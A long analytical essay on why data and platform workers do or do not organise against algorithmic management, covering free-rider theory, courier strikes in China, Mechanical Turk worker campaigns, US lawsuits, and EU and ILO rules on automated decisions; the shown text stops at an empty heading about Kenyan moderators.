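In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a common interest may fail to act on it. If a protest wins higher pay for everyone, people who stayed home get the raise too, so each person is better off letting others protest. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Suppose 1,000 people label images for a platform, and a campaign could win each of them $200 a year. Joining costs $20 in lost working time, and each person who joins raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. If everybody joins, the campaign is certain to succeed and each worker ends up $180 better off. But joining raises a worker's own expected gain by only 20 cents (0.1% of $200), far less than the $20 it costs. Workers who think only of their own income will therefore stay out whatever the others do, and nobody will get the raise.

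In a team of five, each person might add 20 percentage points to the chance of success. Joining would then bring an expected $40 at the same $20 cost, which is why Olson thought small groups would find it easier to act. The risk of retaliation can cancel this advantage. If joining also carries a 2% chance of losing an account that brings in $5,000 a year, the expected cost rises from $20 to $120, and even the team of five will do nothing.

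Unions can get round the problem by offering benefits that only members receive. Wood and colleagues mention freelancers' unions that provide training and insurance. Olson's theory explains less well why people also join protests that could never benefit them enough personally to justify the effort. In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach* gives psychologists' usual explanation, that people who identify with a group feel and act as members of it, as well as weighing up their own gains.

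In the 1970s, the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald took a different approach to explaining protest. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) summarises their school's argument that inequality exists in almost every society, so it can't explain why people protest in one place and not in another. On this view, protest depends on whether an organisation can bring together the necessary resources, such as money, staff and contacts. For example, moderators in two offices might suffer equally from violent footage, but only those with a union or a lawyer would act.

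*'Algorithm Breakers' Are Not a Different 'Species'* examines Deliveroo riders in Belgium, most of them students. The riders protested when Deliveroo ended an arrangement that had let them work as employees of another organisation. That grievance seems to have set off the protest, but union membership seems to have depended more on whether unions approached them. The riders were not hostile to unions, and the main reason they hadn't joined one seemed to be that unions had made little effort to reach them.

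### From dissatisfaction to action

John Kelly's *Rethinking Industrial Relations* (1998) uses both grievances and organisation to explain collective action. In Kelly's account, dissatisfied workers must come to see their treatment as unjust, not just unpleasant, and blame their employer for it rather than themselves or bad luck. They must also see themselves as a group whose interests differ from the employer's, and believe that acting together could work. Leaders help at every stage by putting the injustice into words, directing the blame and persuading workers that they can win.

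Van Zomeren and colleagues measured how strongly three of these beliefs correlate with collective action. They combined 182 samples from earlier research, of which 65 were on injustice, 53 on efficacy (the belief that the group can change things) and 64 on identity. The table shows the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Belief or feeling | All measures of collective action | Behaviour only |
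|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The correlations in the middle column are higher mainly because most studies asked people whether they supported a protest or intended to join one. Fewer measured what people did, and some of those relied on self-reports. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so a sense of injustice accounts for about 4% of the differences in behaviour, and identity accounts for about 9%. The correlation for injustice comes from only ten samples and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.34, so the order of the three is uncertain.

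Anger and resentment correlated more strongly with collective action (0.49) than the view that something was unfair did (0.34). Injustice also predicted collective action better when the problem came from a particular event or issue (0.41) than when it was built into society (0.28), although the type of group studied could explain part of this difference. A sudden pay cut may therefore mobilise data workers more than years of low wages do.

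Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, later extended the analysis to 403 samples with 123,707 people and added morality as a fourth motive. Engineers who protest military contracts are probably motivated more by moral conviction than by a sense that they have been wronged themselves.

A correlation between feeling wronged and protesting doesn't prove that the feeling leads to the protest. Protesters may become angrier because of what they hear at meetings, or a friend in the union may both stir up a worker's anger and bring them along. To address this, Van Zomeren and colleagues compared studies in which researchers had manipulated the belief that people had been wronged, or measured it before the action, with the remaining studies. The average correlation for injustice was 0.37 in the first group and 0.36 in the rest, and they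 concluded that injustice is a cause. This is good evidence, but measuring a belief first doesn't rule out the friend's influence, and experiments on people's intentions are weak evidence of who will risk their job.

Van Zomeren and colleagues analysed only studies of perceived injustice and left out those of people's objective conditions, which is a larger problem for Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's argument. They note that historical research has found only a weak link between objective conditions and unrest. An American study of soldiers found that military policemen were happier with their slow promotions than airmen were with their rapid ones, because the policemen compared themselves with each other. A labeller in Nairobi may likewise compare their pay with pay for other jobs in the city, and not with what an American contractor earns for similar tasks. So even if perceived injustice causes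 collective action, the workers whom an algorithm harms most may not be the ones who feel most wronged.

### When algorithmic harm unites workers and when it isolates them

Suppose a platform cuts its rate for drawing a box around a car from five cents to four. Everyone who does this task loses a fifth of their pay for it on the same day and knows which company made the change. Nobody can attribute the loss to their own poor work, and anyone who opens a workers' forum will find others complaining. So workers can fairly easily see the cut as unjust, blame the platform and see themselves as a group.

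A suspension for "violating community guidelines" is much harder to organise around. The worker rarely learns the reason, or whether it has happened to anyone else. They may assume that they made a mistake, and so may their colleagues. If the platform owns the forum where they could have asked, they may also have lost access to it.

Some harms affect many people at once but look like an individual problem to each of them. If 1,000 workers with 92% accuracy took the 20-item test in the earlier example, about 212 would fail by chance, and each would see only their own score. They would have to compare results to discover that the pass mark was at fault.

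Scores may even discourage collective action. Van Zomeren and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to act when they feel their group is worse off than another. Feeling personally worse off than the people around them is less likely to lead to action and can damage their wellbeing. Accuracy scores and rankings encourage workers to compare themselves with colleagues, whereas an organiser would want them to focus on the company.

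Workers may also blame the wrong target when software makes the decisions. If an algorithm angers them, they can bargain only with whoever controls it, and a labeller may not know whether the client, the platform or a subcontractor chose the pass mark. Meta's employees, by contrast, knew which executive to blame for the recording programme, which may partly explain why their petition spread so quickly.

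Workers may resent algorithmic control without organising against it. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (Van der Heijden, 2025) reports that, in three surveys of 435 European online workers, perceived surveillance undermined their trust and sense of fairness. Mohammad Amir Anwar, who studied remote workers in five African countries, describes everyday resistance that stays largely hidden from platforms. Such individual workarounds can make a bad system bearable, but they leave its rules in place for everyone else. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026) points out that platforms can also adapt to these workarounds, leaving workers with less room to act than before.

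### Food couriers in China

*Delivering Solidarity* (2021), by the Harvard sociologist Ya-Wen Lei, draws on 68 interviews and 87 cases of protest to compare two ways Meituan and Ele.me organised their couriers. On what Lei called service platforms, couriers belonged to a station and had a supervisor. On gig platforms, they had no common workplace, and software assigned their deliveries. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lei was surprised to find that the gig couriers went on strike and protested more often, even though they mostly didn't know each other.

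The gig couriers distrusted the software's decisions and had no manager to complain to in person. Their contracts let the company change fees and rules on its own. When it did, the change affected many couriers at once, and they discussed it in social media groups. Four or five couriers, who often met for dinner after work, typically planned the strikes. These organisers tended to work full-time and earn more than other couriers, and some had learned in factories how to protest. The companies at least partly backed down several times.

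To deter free-riding, the strike's organisers also recruited about ten others to patrol the streets, where they attacked couriers who kept working or damaged their scooters. Some restaurant owners, who resented the platforms' commissions, gave strikers free food. These tactics wouldn't work for people labelling images at home, since they can't see who is still logged in.

*The Old Conflict in the New Economy?* (Zhao and Luo, 2023) disputes the finding that gig couriers strike more. One of the two researchers worked as a courier in southern China for 18 months. During the fieldwork, couriers attached to stations in the area held at least five strikes, and no news outlet reported any of them. Lei's data came partly from news reports, which mostly cover large strikes, and censors quickly delete social media posts about strikes, so Lei may have undercounted strikes at the stations.

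*Resistance under the Radar* (Liu and Friedman, 2021) also found small strikes among couriers, organised on the messaging app WeChat and aimed at the subcontractors who directly employed them. According to *Small-scale worker resistance impacts food delivery economy in China* (Dean, 2021), the couriers could strike from anywhere and stay out of sight, although they did not always succeed. Such a strike affects a subcontractor immediately because meal deliveries can't be postponed to the next day.

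As Zhao and Luo summarise Lei's study, software controlled both groups and gave both grievances, so Lei's count, even if right, doesn't show that algorithms caused the difference. The gig couriers also had weaker contracts and no supervisor to calm a dispute, and Lei argued that these conditions made the grievances worse. The comparison best supports the narrower claim that control by software is more likely to lead to protest when workers have nobody to complain to. That description fits task platforms well, but couriers have the advantage of living in the same city, where they can meet for dinner. Chan (2025), in *Dynamics of Platform Architecture and Labor Unrest*, applied Lei's ideas to strikes by Foodpanda riders in Hong Kong and found that conditions outside the workplace mattered too.

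### Online freelancers in Asia and Africa

Wood and colleagues studied online freelancers in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, who were much more scattered than the couriers. They interviewed 107 freelancers and surveyed 658, whose work included programming, translation, transcription and marketing. Of those surveyed, 78% rarely or never talked face to face with other platform workers, but 58% were in touch with some online at least once a week. The freelancers warned each other about scams and advised newcomers on what to charge.

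In the survey, 71% of the freelancers were interested in joining with others to raise their pay, and only 9% were not. But only 22% were in favour of organising a union or workers' association, and 44% were against it. Some interviewees thought unions at home were corrupt or useless, and others worried that a union would lead to higher taxes.

The way freelancers saw themselves was another obstacle. Nearly all respondents (94%) wanted to be their own boss, and few interviewees called themselves workers or their clients employers. Freelancers with good ratings often passed jobs on to people with weaker ones, so one freelancer could be another's client. Their online groups were also divided by nationality, occupation and platform. Freelancers mostly talked to others from their own country, even though a rule could affect everyone on a platform.

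Many also doubted that a union could achieve anything. Among respondents, 43% felt easily replaceable, while 30% did not. Ayub, a translator in Kenya, said that if freelancers in Nairobi refused a low rate, clients would "just take the job somewhere else", such as Nigeria or the Philippines.

These results show how dispersal and competition affect organising, but they are weaker evidence about algorithmic harm. Most of the freelancers felt they had a good deal of control over their work, and the study did not compare people working under strict and lenient software. The interviews date from 2014 and 2015, and the survey's response rates on its two platforms were 30% and 7%.

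Union victories can make workers more optimistic about unions. *Winning is Contagious* (2026), an American study, combined union election results since 1961 with an experiment on 9,000 low-wage workers. Narrow union victories led to more victories in the same state and industry. In the experiment, news of recent wins increased workers' support for unions and their belief that colleagues supported them too. News that employers were short of workers had little effect. *Labor Market Tightness and Union Activity* (Pezold, Jäger and Nüß, 2023) likewise found that believing jobs were plentiful had only a small effect.

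American workers may therefore hold back from collective action more because they doubt their colleagues than because they fear unemployment. That would help organisers, who can publicise a victory more easily than they can create jobs. However, it does not answer Ayub's objection, because a shortage of workers in Kenya would only give clients another reason to go elsewhere.

### Surveys of algorithmic management and unions

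A direct test would measure how tightly software controls workers and whether the most tightly controlled become more supportive of unions. No published survey of data workers appears to have done this. The closest evidence is Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), which covers American workers in general. Union members were 82% more likely than other workers to say that software regularly assigned their schedules and tasks.

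This could mean that algorithmic management drives people into unions or, as Equitable Growth suggests, that unions make their members more aware of it. Some union contracts require employers to disclose the software they use. In a separate survey of 1,634 union members in early 2025, those with more contract provisions on automated management said they understood the tools better. Each extra provision was associated with self-rated understanding 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale, after adjusting for sector, union and personal characteristics.

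If unions teach workers to notice algorithms, complaints about algorithms are weak evidence that algorithms led those workers to organise. For example, moderators who were already angry about their pay might have learned from an organiser how the software set their targets. Their later complaint about the software could be accurate even if it wasn't why they joined the union.

Vandaele, Piasna and Zwysen found in *Are platform workers willing to unionize?* that 13.4% of platform workers in 14 European countries belonged to a union. They describe this as more a coincidence than a result of organising on the platforms. The figure is therefore not evidence that algorithmic management has encouraged people to unionise, and they list such management among the obstacles to unionising.

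### What stops workers from organising

Messaging apps help scattered workers find each other but do not replace a workplace. For *Organizing in the Digital Age* (2026), Reiber, Chator and colleagues interviewed 17 people in American unions who organised through apps such as Discord and WhatsApp. The apps had become essential, but organisers struggled with security, too many messages and a lack of trust. When the British union UNISON tried to set up "virtual branches" on the web in 2008, participation barely changed.

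Employers may also be able to see what workers write. In a European survey described in WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), two-thirds of online platform workers said their communications were monitored, and half said their screens were. Even if the software has nothing to do with unions, workers who don't know what their employer records may avoid typing the word "strike".

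Some employers deliberately use such tools against unions. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, studied 142 documents on union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They found 33 instances of digital surveillance, more than of any other tactic, and 19 of "spacing", or keeping workers apart. They did not seek the employers' side, and one of the researchers had helped organise the Boston campaign, so the study shows how employers can use technology but not how often they do. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power* (2026) points out that American labour law dates from a time when spying on a union meant watching workers through binoculars.

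Confidentiality agreements, which can stop workers from reporting harm, also make it harder for them to find allies. A rater who can't name the client or describe the task will struggle to reach others on the same project. Even an unenforceable clause may silence someone who can't afford a lawyer. The Data Workers' Inquiry, in which 25 data workers from ten countries studied their own workplaces, gave participants access to lawyers, union representatives and trauma therapists. According to Miceli, Dinika and colleagues in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, the project also favoured people with experience of organising, who would know how to handle the risks. Published accounts of data work may therefore come disproportionately from the best-protected workers.

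Platforms can remove an organiser by closing their account, and outsourcing firms can do it by not renewing their contract. Either can happen for ordinary reasons, so retaliation is hard to prove. Short contracts also reduce what a worker can gain from a campaign. Suppose it takes a year to win the $200 raise in the earlier example, and workers are on three-month contracts with an 80% chance of renewal each time. Only 41% will still be there after four renewals (0.8⁴), so the raise is worth about $82 to someone deciding whether to join now.

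The law also makes organizing harder. Wood and colleagues note that American competition law can prevent freelancers from bargaining together, because it may treat them as separate businesses fixing a price. US employees generally have to win union recognition company by company, as Sum and colleagues explain, which is difficult when several subcontractors supply workers for one client's project. Engineers on H-1B visas depend on their employer for the right to stay in the country, so if they lose their job, they may also have to leave.

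The client's power over the outsourcing firm may be the hardest obstacle to collective action. A firm that agrees to higher wages has to accept a smaller profit or ask the client for more money, and the client can take the work to another firm or country. A successful strike could therefore leave the strikers without jobs. Clients may also leave for other reasons, but workers who have seen a contract end soon after colleagues spoke out may be afraid to organize whatever the reason was.

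Zhao and Luo distinguish the power workers get from joining together from the power they get from their position, for instance because an employer would struggle to do without them. Couriers have a lot of positional power at noon. Most labellers have little, since a dataset can usually arrive a week late or come from somewhere else. Moderators may have more, at least where a social network needs people who know a particular language and has to keep its queues moving every day.

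### What each explanation predicts

The different explanations lead to different predictions about where and when workers will act.

| Main cause of action | Where action should be most common | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the system | Among the workers it harms most, soon after the harm begins or gets worse | Similar workers with the same contacts act just as often without the harm |
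| A common workplace | In offices, even if software controls home workers more tightly | Home workers act as often as office workers with similar grievances |
| Legal protection | Where workers can organise or sue without losing their jobs | Workers for the same company act equally often under strong and weak laws |
| Outside help | Where a union, lawyer or campaign group has arrived | Workers organise just as often without any such help |

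If harm is the main cause of protests, they should follow a pay cut or a wave of suspensions and fade once the company reverses it. If outside help matters more, workers may put up with the same conditions for years and act only when a lawyer takes an interest. The workers' demands are a less reliable guide to the cause than the timing of their protests, because a lawyer will stress whichever harm a court can recognise.

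The effect of one cause may also depend on another. Suppose that 20% of office workers join a protest when the software harms them badly and 5% when it harms them slightly, while 1% of home workers join in either case. A researcher who studied only home workers would conclude that harm makes no difference, and one who studied only office workers would think it was the main cause. Both would miss that harm leads to action only when workers have some means of acting.

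To tell these possibilities apart, researchers also need to study groups that stayed quiet. Zhao and Luo did this on a small scale by comparing couriers at two restaurants and two coffee shops. Although the delivery arrangements were similar, the couriers' reactions ranged from grudging consent to an open strike. For data workers, complaints written before any union or lawyer arrived would be especially useful. If workers were already blaming the scoring or the suspensions, the grievance cannot have come from the organisers.

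## Organising on task platforms

On task platforms, software controls the work closely and workers almost never meet. Mechanical Turk workers still reviewed their clients, wrote rules for academics and campaigned against mass rejections. They usually had help from researchers, and most of what they gained depended on the goodwill of clients or Amazon. App drivers gained more with the help of a union and lawyers, who won them a legal right based on their complaint about software.

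### Turkopticon

Mechanical Turk gave clients far more information about workers than it gave workers about clients. A client could see a worker's approval rate, while workers saw little more than the client's name, the task and the price. Workers also had to verify their identity, while clients could stay anonymous, according to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

Irani (2015) describes a collaboration with the platform's workers that began in 2008. The researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman posted a task asking workers what their bill of rights should contain. About half of the 67 respondents complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections. The researchers had not yet offered them a campaign to join, so the grievance did not come from an organiser, although a question about rights does invite complaints.

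Irani and Silberman then built Turkopticon, a free browser extension. Workers who installed it saw other workers' reviews next to each client's name in the list of tasks. Reviewers scored clients on how well they communicated, how generously and promptly they paid, and how fairly they judged the work. If two clients each offered 50 cents for a survey, a worker could now see that one of them often refused to pay.

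Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov tested the effects of client reviews in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020). They found that working for clients with good reviews effectively paid 40% more than working for clients with bad ones, because the tasks took less time and the clients rejected less work. In another experiment, clients with good reviews got their tasks done faster. The reviews therefore helped workers choose clients and gave clients a reason to treat workers well, though these results don't show that pay rose across the platform.

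Turkopticon also avoided much of the free-rider problem. Reading the reviews helped a worker immediately, even if no other worker acted on them. Writing a review took time and mainly benefited others, but the system needed only some workers to do it. Turkopticon's main weakness was that a client with a bad reputation could open a new account.

### Dynamo and the academic guidelines

Many other improvements required workers to agree on a demand. *We Are Dynamo*, by Salehi, Irani and colleagues, found that workers' forums were good at simple cooperation, such as raising about $200 for a girl in a struggling family at Christmas, but had more trouble when members needed to agree on a position.

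The researchers spent over a year reading forums and talking to more than 100 workers. Most of these workers thought a union would be impractical. New people joined the platform every day, some stayed only for days or weeks, and a job for one client might last a few minutes. Many workers had chosen the platform because they liked being independent. Some feared that Amazon or its clients would blacklist them as agitators, and others feared that higher wages would drive the work away.

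In 2014, the researchers and a group of workers launched Dynamo, a website for organising one action at a time. To join, a worker needed more than 100 approved tasks and had to complete a small task on Mechanical Turk to get a registration code. Dynamo kept no record of which worker had received which code, and members used random names such as "light_dragonfly". This made retaliation harder and kept old quarrels between forums out of the discussion. But the registration task left Dynamo dependent on Mechanical Turk, because Amazon could have blocked new members by closing the researchers' account.

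Members could propose an idea in up to 140 characters. The idea became a campaign if it got at least 25 votes in favour and more votes for than against. In the first six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns.

The first campaign began in response to an attack on Turkopticon. An academic had added fake reviews to the site as an experiment, which a university ethics committee had approved. Workers who relied on the reviews spent several days tracking down the person responsible. Some of Turkopticon's users and maintainers then proposed guidelines to teach academics and ethics committees about fair pay, privacy and respect for workers' communities.

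Enthusiasm faded within weeks, leaving the guidelines half-written until one worker spent 20 hours finishing the first draft. Two others then argued over whether clients could ask workers to download software, which Amazon's rules forbade. The researchers suggested a deadline for settling the argument and arranged for a major academic blog to publish the guidelines. They also drafted a missing section on what to do about violations, but backed down because some workers thought it restricted their options.

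171 workers and 45 researchers signed. Some academics began to mention the guidelines in their tasks, but nobody had to follow them, and the signatures aren't evidence that pay improved. The campaign also began with a grievance about a person's behaviour, not an algorithm. This fits van Zomeren and colleagues' finding that people are more likely to act over a particular event than over a long-standing condition.

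### The emails to Jeff Bezos

Dynamo's second campaign began in October 2014 and asked workers to write to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos. It was partly a reaction to news stories that portrayed them as powerless cogs in a machine. The organisers wanted Bezos and the public to see workers as people who deserved respect, fair treatment and open communication.

After weeks of discussion, only six workers had written letters, and the organiser concluded that nobody was interested. Some of the researchers knew journalists and, with the group's permission, asked them for advice on publicity. They then set a deadline for the letters. The organisers also raised $60 to post a three-minute paid task that told other workers about the campaign. Another burst of activity followed an article in *The Guardian*.

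When Salehi and colleagues wrote their paper, 21 workers had posted letters on the site, and others had probably written privately. Two early writers had received personal replies, and one of them reported action on a request. Salehi and colleagues consider the campaign a success because it achieved its goal of positive publicity. That is a modest test, and they were judging a project they had helped to run. The letters do not seem to have changed how Amazon set its rules.

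One worker worried that the publicity would attract legislators and threaten crowd work altogether. The researchers invited him to help edit the campaign's goals and write his own letter. This patient work took a lot of time, and a researcher could do it as part of a university job, but workers had to give up paid tasks to do it.

### Daemo

One idea on Dynamo was a platform like Mechanical Turk that workers would run themselves. Michael Bernstein, one of Dynamo's creators, led a Stanford University team that tried something similar with Daemo. Volunteers from many countries helped design and build it.

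Daemo was a response to unclear instructions, unreliable ratings and rules that Amazon made without consulting workers. Clients first tried out a task on a few workers so they could fix confusing instructions before posting the rest of the work. The rating system gave clients a reason to rate workers honestly, because the workers they rated highly got early access to those clients' next tasks. Workers were also meant to have a say in how the platform was run.

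Daemo never became a serious rival to Mechanical Turk. A new platform has to attract clients and workers at once, because clients go where there are many workers and workers go where there are many tasks. Fairer rules could appeal to workers but gave clients little reason to move, especially if the work cost more.

### Mass rejections

Turkopticon's reviews could warn workers about a client but could not restore a worker's approval rate after a mass rejection. Over time, Turkopticon also became a campaign group that made demands of Amazon.

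In August 2022, a client called AI Insights posted more than 70,000 tasks in a normally quiet season. Some workers completed hundreds of them before realising that the company was rejecting everything without explanation. They lost their pay, and many also lost access to other work, since most clients required an approval rate of 99%. When workers asked Amazon for help, it said it couldn't get involved in disputes between workers and clients. AI Insights later reappeared under a new name.

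This account comes from Krystal Kauffman and Adrienne Williams's article in Stanford Social Innovation Review. Kauffman was an organiser at Turkopticon, so the article gives the workers' side. Kauffman and Williams also allege that Amazon officials tried to infiltrate almost all of Turkopticon's forums.

A mass rejection, like a pay cut, affects many workers at once, which makes it easier to organise around than one worker's suspension. The harm came partly from AI Insights, which chose to reject the tasks, and partly from Amazon's formula for the approval rate.

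Amazon could have reduced the damage by changing the formula, as Turkopticon proposed in its petition. But the workers had no right to negotiate over it and few ways to pressure the company. Even if Amazon had agreed, the change would have ended when it closed Mechanical Turk in September 2026.

### Lawsuits against data-work platforms

Some American data workers have gone to court instead. In December 2024, a former worker on Scale AI's Outlier platform sued the company in California, alleging that it had misclassified workers as contractors and underpaid them. In January 2025, another worker filed a similar suit, and a group of workers sued over psychological harm from violent and disturbing tasks. Surge AI, which runs the platform DataAnnotation, faced a group lawsuit over contractor status in May 2025, and workers have made similar claims against Mercor, which recruits experts to train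 models.

The pay cases depend on employment status because California's rules on minimum wages and overtime protect employees, not contractors. To treat someone as a contractor, a company generally has to prove that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person independently runs a business doing the same kind of work. A company that sells labelled data may struggle to show that labelling is outside its usual business.

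Algorithmic management can help workers prove in a legal case that a platform controls their work, because timers, hidden tests and automatic suspensions are all evidence of that control. The workers' main complaint may still be low pay, with the software used as evidence that the platform owes them more.

Group lawsuits make small claims worth pursuing, since few people would hire a lawyer over a few hundred dollars. But a contract may require workers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that employers can use such contracts to prevent group claims. A company can also settle, which may bring workers some money without a ruling on whether they were employees.

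Workers can't count on the government to pursue these claims. The US Department of Labor investigated Scale AI's compliance with federal labour law but dropped the case in May 2025.

### How Uber drivers used data protection law

In 2020, British drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where the company has its international headquarters. They argued that an algorithm had unlawfully dismissed drivers for suspected fraud. The App Drivers and Couriers Union backed them, although Uber didn't recognise it for bargaining. According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, the drivers cited more than 1,000 dismissals from the previous two years. Individual drivers had complained to Uber before, but the company had not accepted that they had been harmed.

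The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a contract makes the decision necessary, but the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

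Article 22 of the GDPR gives people legal rights over automated decisions made about them. A driver dismissed by software can use it, but a Google engineer who objects to a military contract can't, however strong the moral argument, because no system has made a decision about the engineer.

Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the dismissals, so the decisions weren't fully automated. A district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber hadn't shown its staff played much more than a symbolic role. The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about the automated decisions. That October, a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

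The ruling could help data workers too. Suppose software flags 200 accounts for low accuracy, and an employee approves all the suspensions in one hour. That is 18 seconds per account, so the platform would struggle to convince a court that a human had really made the decisions. If the employee reviewed the disputed answers and sometimes overruled the software, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply.

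In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article more broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on that score. An approval rate that clients use to exclude workers might count for the same reason, although the ruling was about credit.

The GDPR can also protect people outside Europe when a company's European office processes their data, so a labeller in Nairobi may have rights against a German platform. But those rights concern data and decisions. They don't guarantee a minimum wage, and a worker who gets an explanation for their dismissal won't necessarily get the job back.

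### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is meant to make it easier to establish whether someone is an employee, and to make algorithmic management fairer and more transparent.

Equinet (2024), a network of equality bodies, explains that under the directive, workers can ask for an explanation and a review of decisions that software makes or supports. If a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of the decision, or pay compensation if that isn't possible. A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account. The staff who oversee the software must be qualified, and they have special protection so that they can overrule it.

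The directive closes a gap in the GDPR by also covering decisions that software only supports. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that Article 22 of the GDPR focuses on decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the directive, workers can ask for reasons without first proving that the human reviewer only rubber-stamped the result.

Platforms must also declare the work in the country where people do it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). This could eventually give governments a better count of data workers on platforms.

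EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had introduced parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

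Germany had made less progress. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, was still asking the government for a draft bill that autumn. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some countries will weaken their existing labour laws.

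The delay matters because workers can't normally use a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law implementing it. A data worker in Germany can already rely on the GDPR in a dispute with Clickworker, a German platform, but has to wait for the directive's extra protections.

The directive covers online work done in the EU, including labelling. Its rules on automated decisions also apply to self-employed workers. The directive should therefore cover a labeller in Italy who gets tasks through a platform, but it does not cover one in Kenya, even if the client is European.

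The directive probably doesn't cover most data workers at outsourcing firms. It defines a platform as a service that organises people's work at a customer's request, at least partly online, using automated monitoring or decision-making. A firm that employs people in an office, on regular shifts and under human managers, would be hard to fit into this definition, although a lawyer could argue that a moderation company with an automated queue qualifies.

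The directive also has a rule on intermediaries, which Mondaq's *The gig is up* describes as a way to stop platforms from using subcontractors to avoid their duties. The rule would help labellers in Spain who were hired by a task platform through an agency. It is unlikely to help a moderator whose employer works for TikTok, because a social network isn't a labour platform. Bronowicka and Kocher think subcontracting is a structural problem even in food delivery, and they favour making platforms employ couriers directly.

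### The global treaty on platform work

On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, at its annual International Labour Conference. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, and that the treaty covers online labelling and moderation. The United States voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained.

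The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to make platforms tell workers about automated systems before they start work. Workers can also ask for a written explanation of any significant automated decision that harms their access to work. If the platform withholds their pay or closes their account, they can ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement".

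Governments have a lot of freedom in how they apply these rules. They can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers. They must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a company might use that requirement to keep its scoring rules secret. The treaty bans account closures on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, but that may not stop a platform from closing an account over one unlucky test result.

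The treaty gives employees the right to any applicable minimum wage, but governments only have to consider such a right for the self-employed. The treaty does not require payment for training and waiting, which Salim Wagner and colleagues had asked for.

De Stefano is more optimistic in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026). De Stefano, a labour law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, stresses that the treaty generally covers self-employed people and makes subcontracting chains visible. Countries that allow intermediaries must decide which duties belong to the intermediary and which to the platform. This could help workers who don't know whom to hold responsible for their pay.

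De Stefano also argues that the right to leave dangerous work should protect online workers from having to keep viewing harmful content. But the treaty limits this right to cases of "imminent and serious danger" to life or health. The right may be hard to apply to a moderator whose distress builds up over months, when no single video seems dangerous enough.

The treaty will take effect 12 months after two countries ratify it, so June 2027 at the earliest, and it will bind only the countries that ratify it. The conference also ran out of time to finish a recommendation with more detailed guidance. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius met the labour minister to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

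The three laws protect workers against automated decisions in different ways:

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | Convention No. 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Software decides alone | Software decides or supports the decision | Software generates the decision |
| What workers can ask for | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Explanation, review, and correction or compensation | Written explanation and, for some decisions, a review |
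| Position in early December 2026 | In force | Four countries met the deadline | Not in force |

### Gains without a recognised union

Workers on data platforms have had the most success with actions that did not need the platform's agreement. On Amazon's platform, for example, they could publish reviews, write guidelines and talk to journalists. Higher pay and fairer rejection rules required a decision by a client or the platform, and workers had little bargaining power with either.

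Unions did much to win the new legal rights, even where no platform had agreed to bargain with them. In *Historic victory for platform workers*, the transport workers' federation ITF credits the treaty to more than eight years of union campaigning. The drivers and couriers who led much of this effort could meet in person and had unions to support them. Data workers may therefore gain rights over algorithms mainly because other people organised, so these laws are weak evidence that harm from software led data workers to act.

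## Moderators and labellers in Kenya

Unlike most platform workers, moderators and labellers at outsourcing firms in Nairobi worked in an office where they saw each other every day. From 2019 onwards, they threatened a strike, sued Meta and Sama, voted to form a union and petitioned parliament. Most of their demands concerned trauma, pay, dismissal and the right to organise. Software was a small part of the grievance, but in court it helped persuade a judge that Meta was the moderators' real employer.

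### Motaung's dismissal and lawsuit

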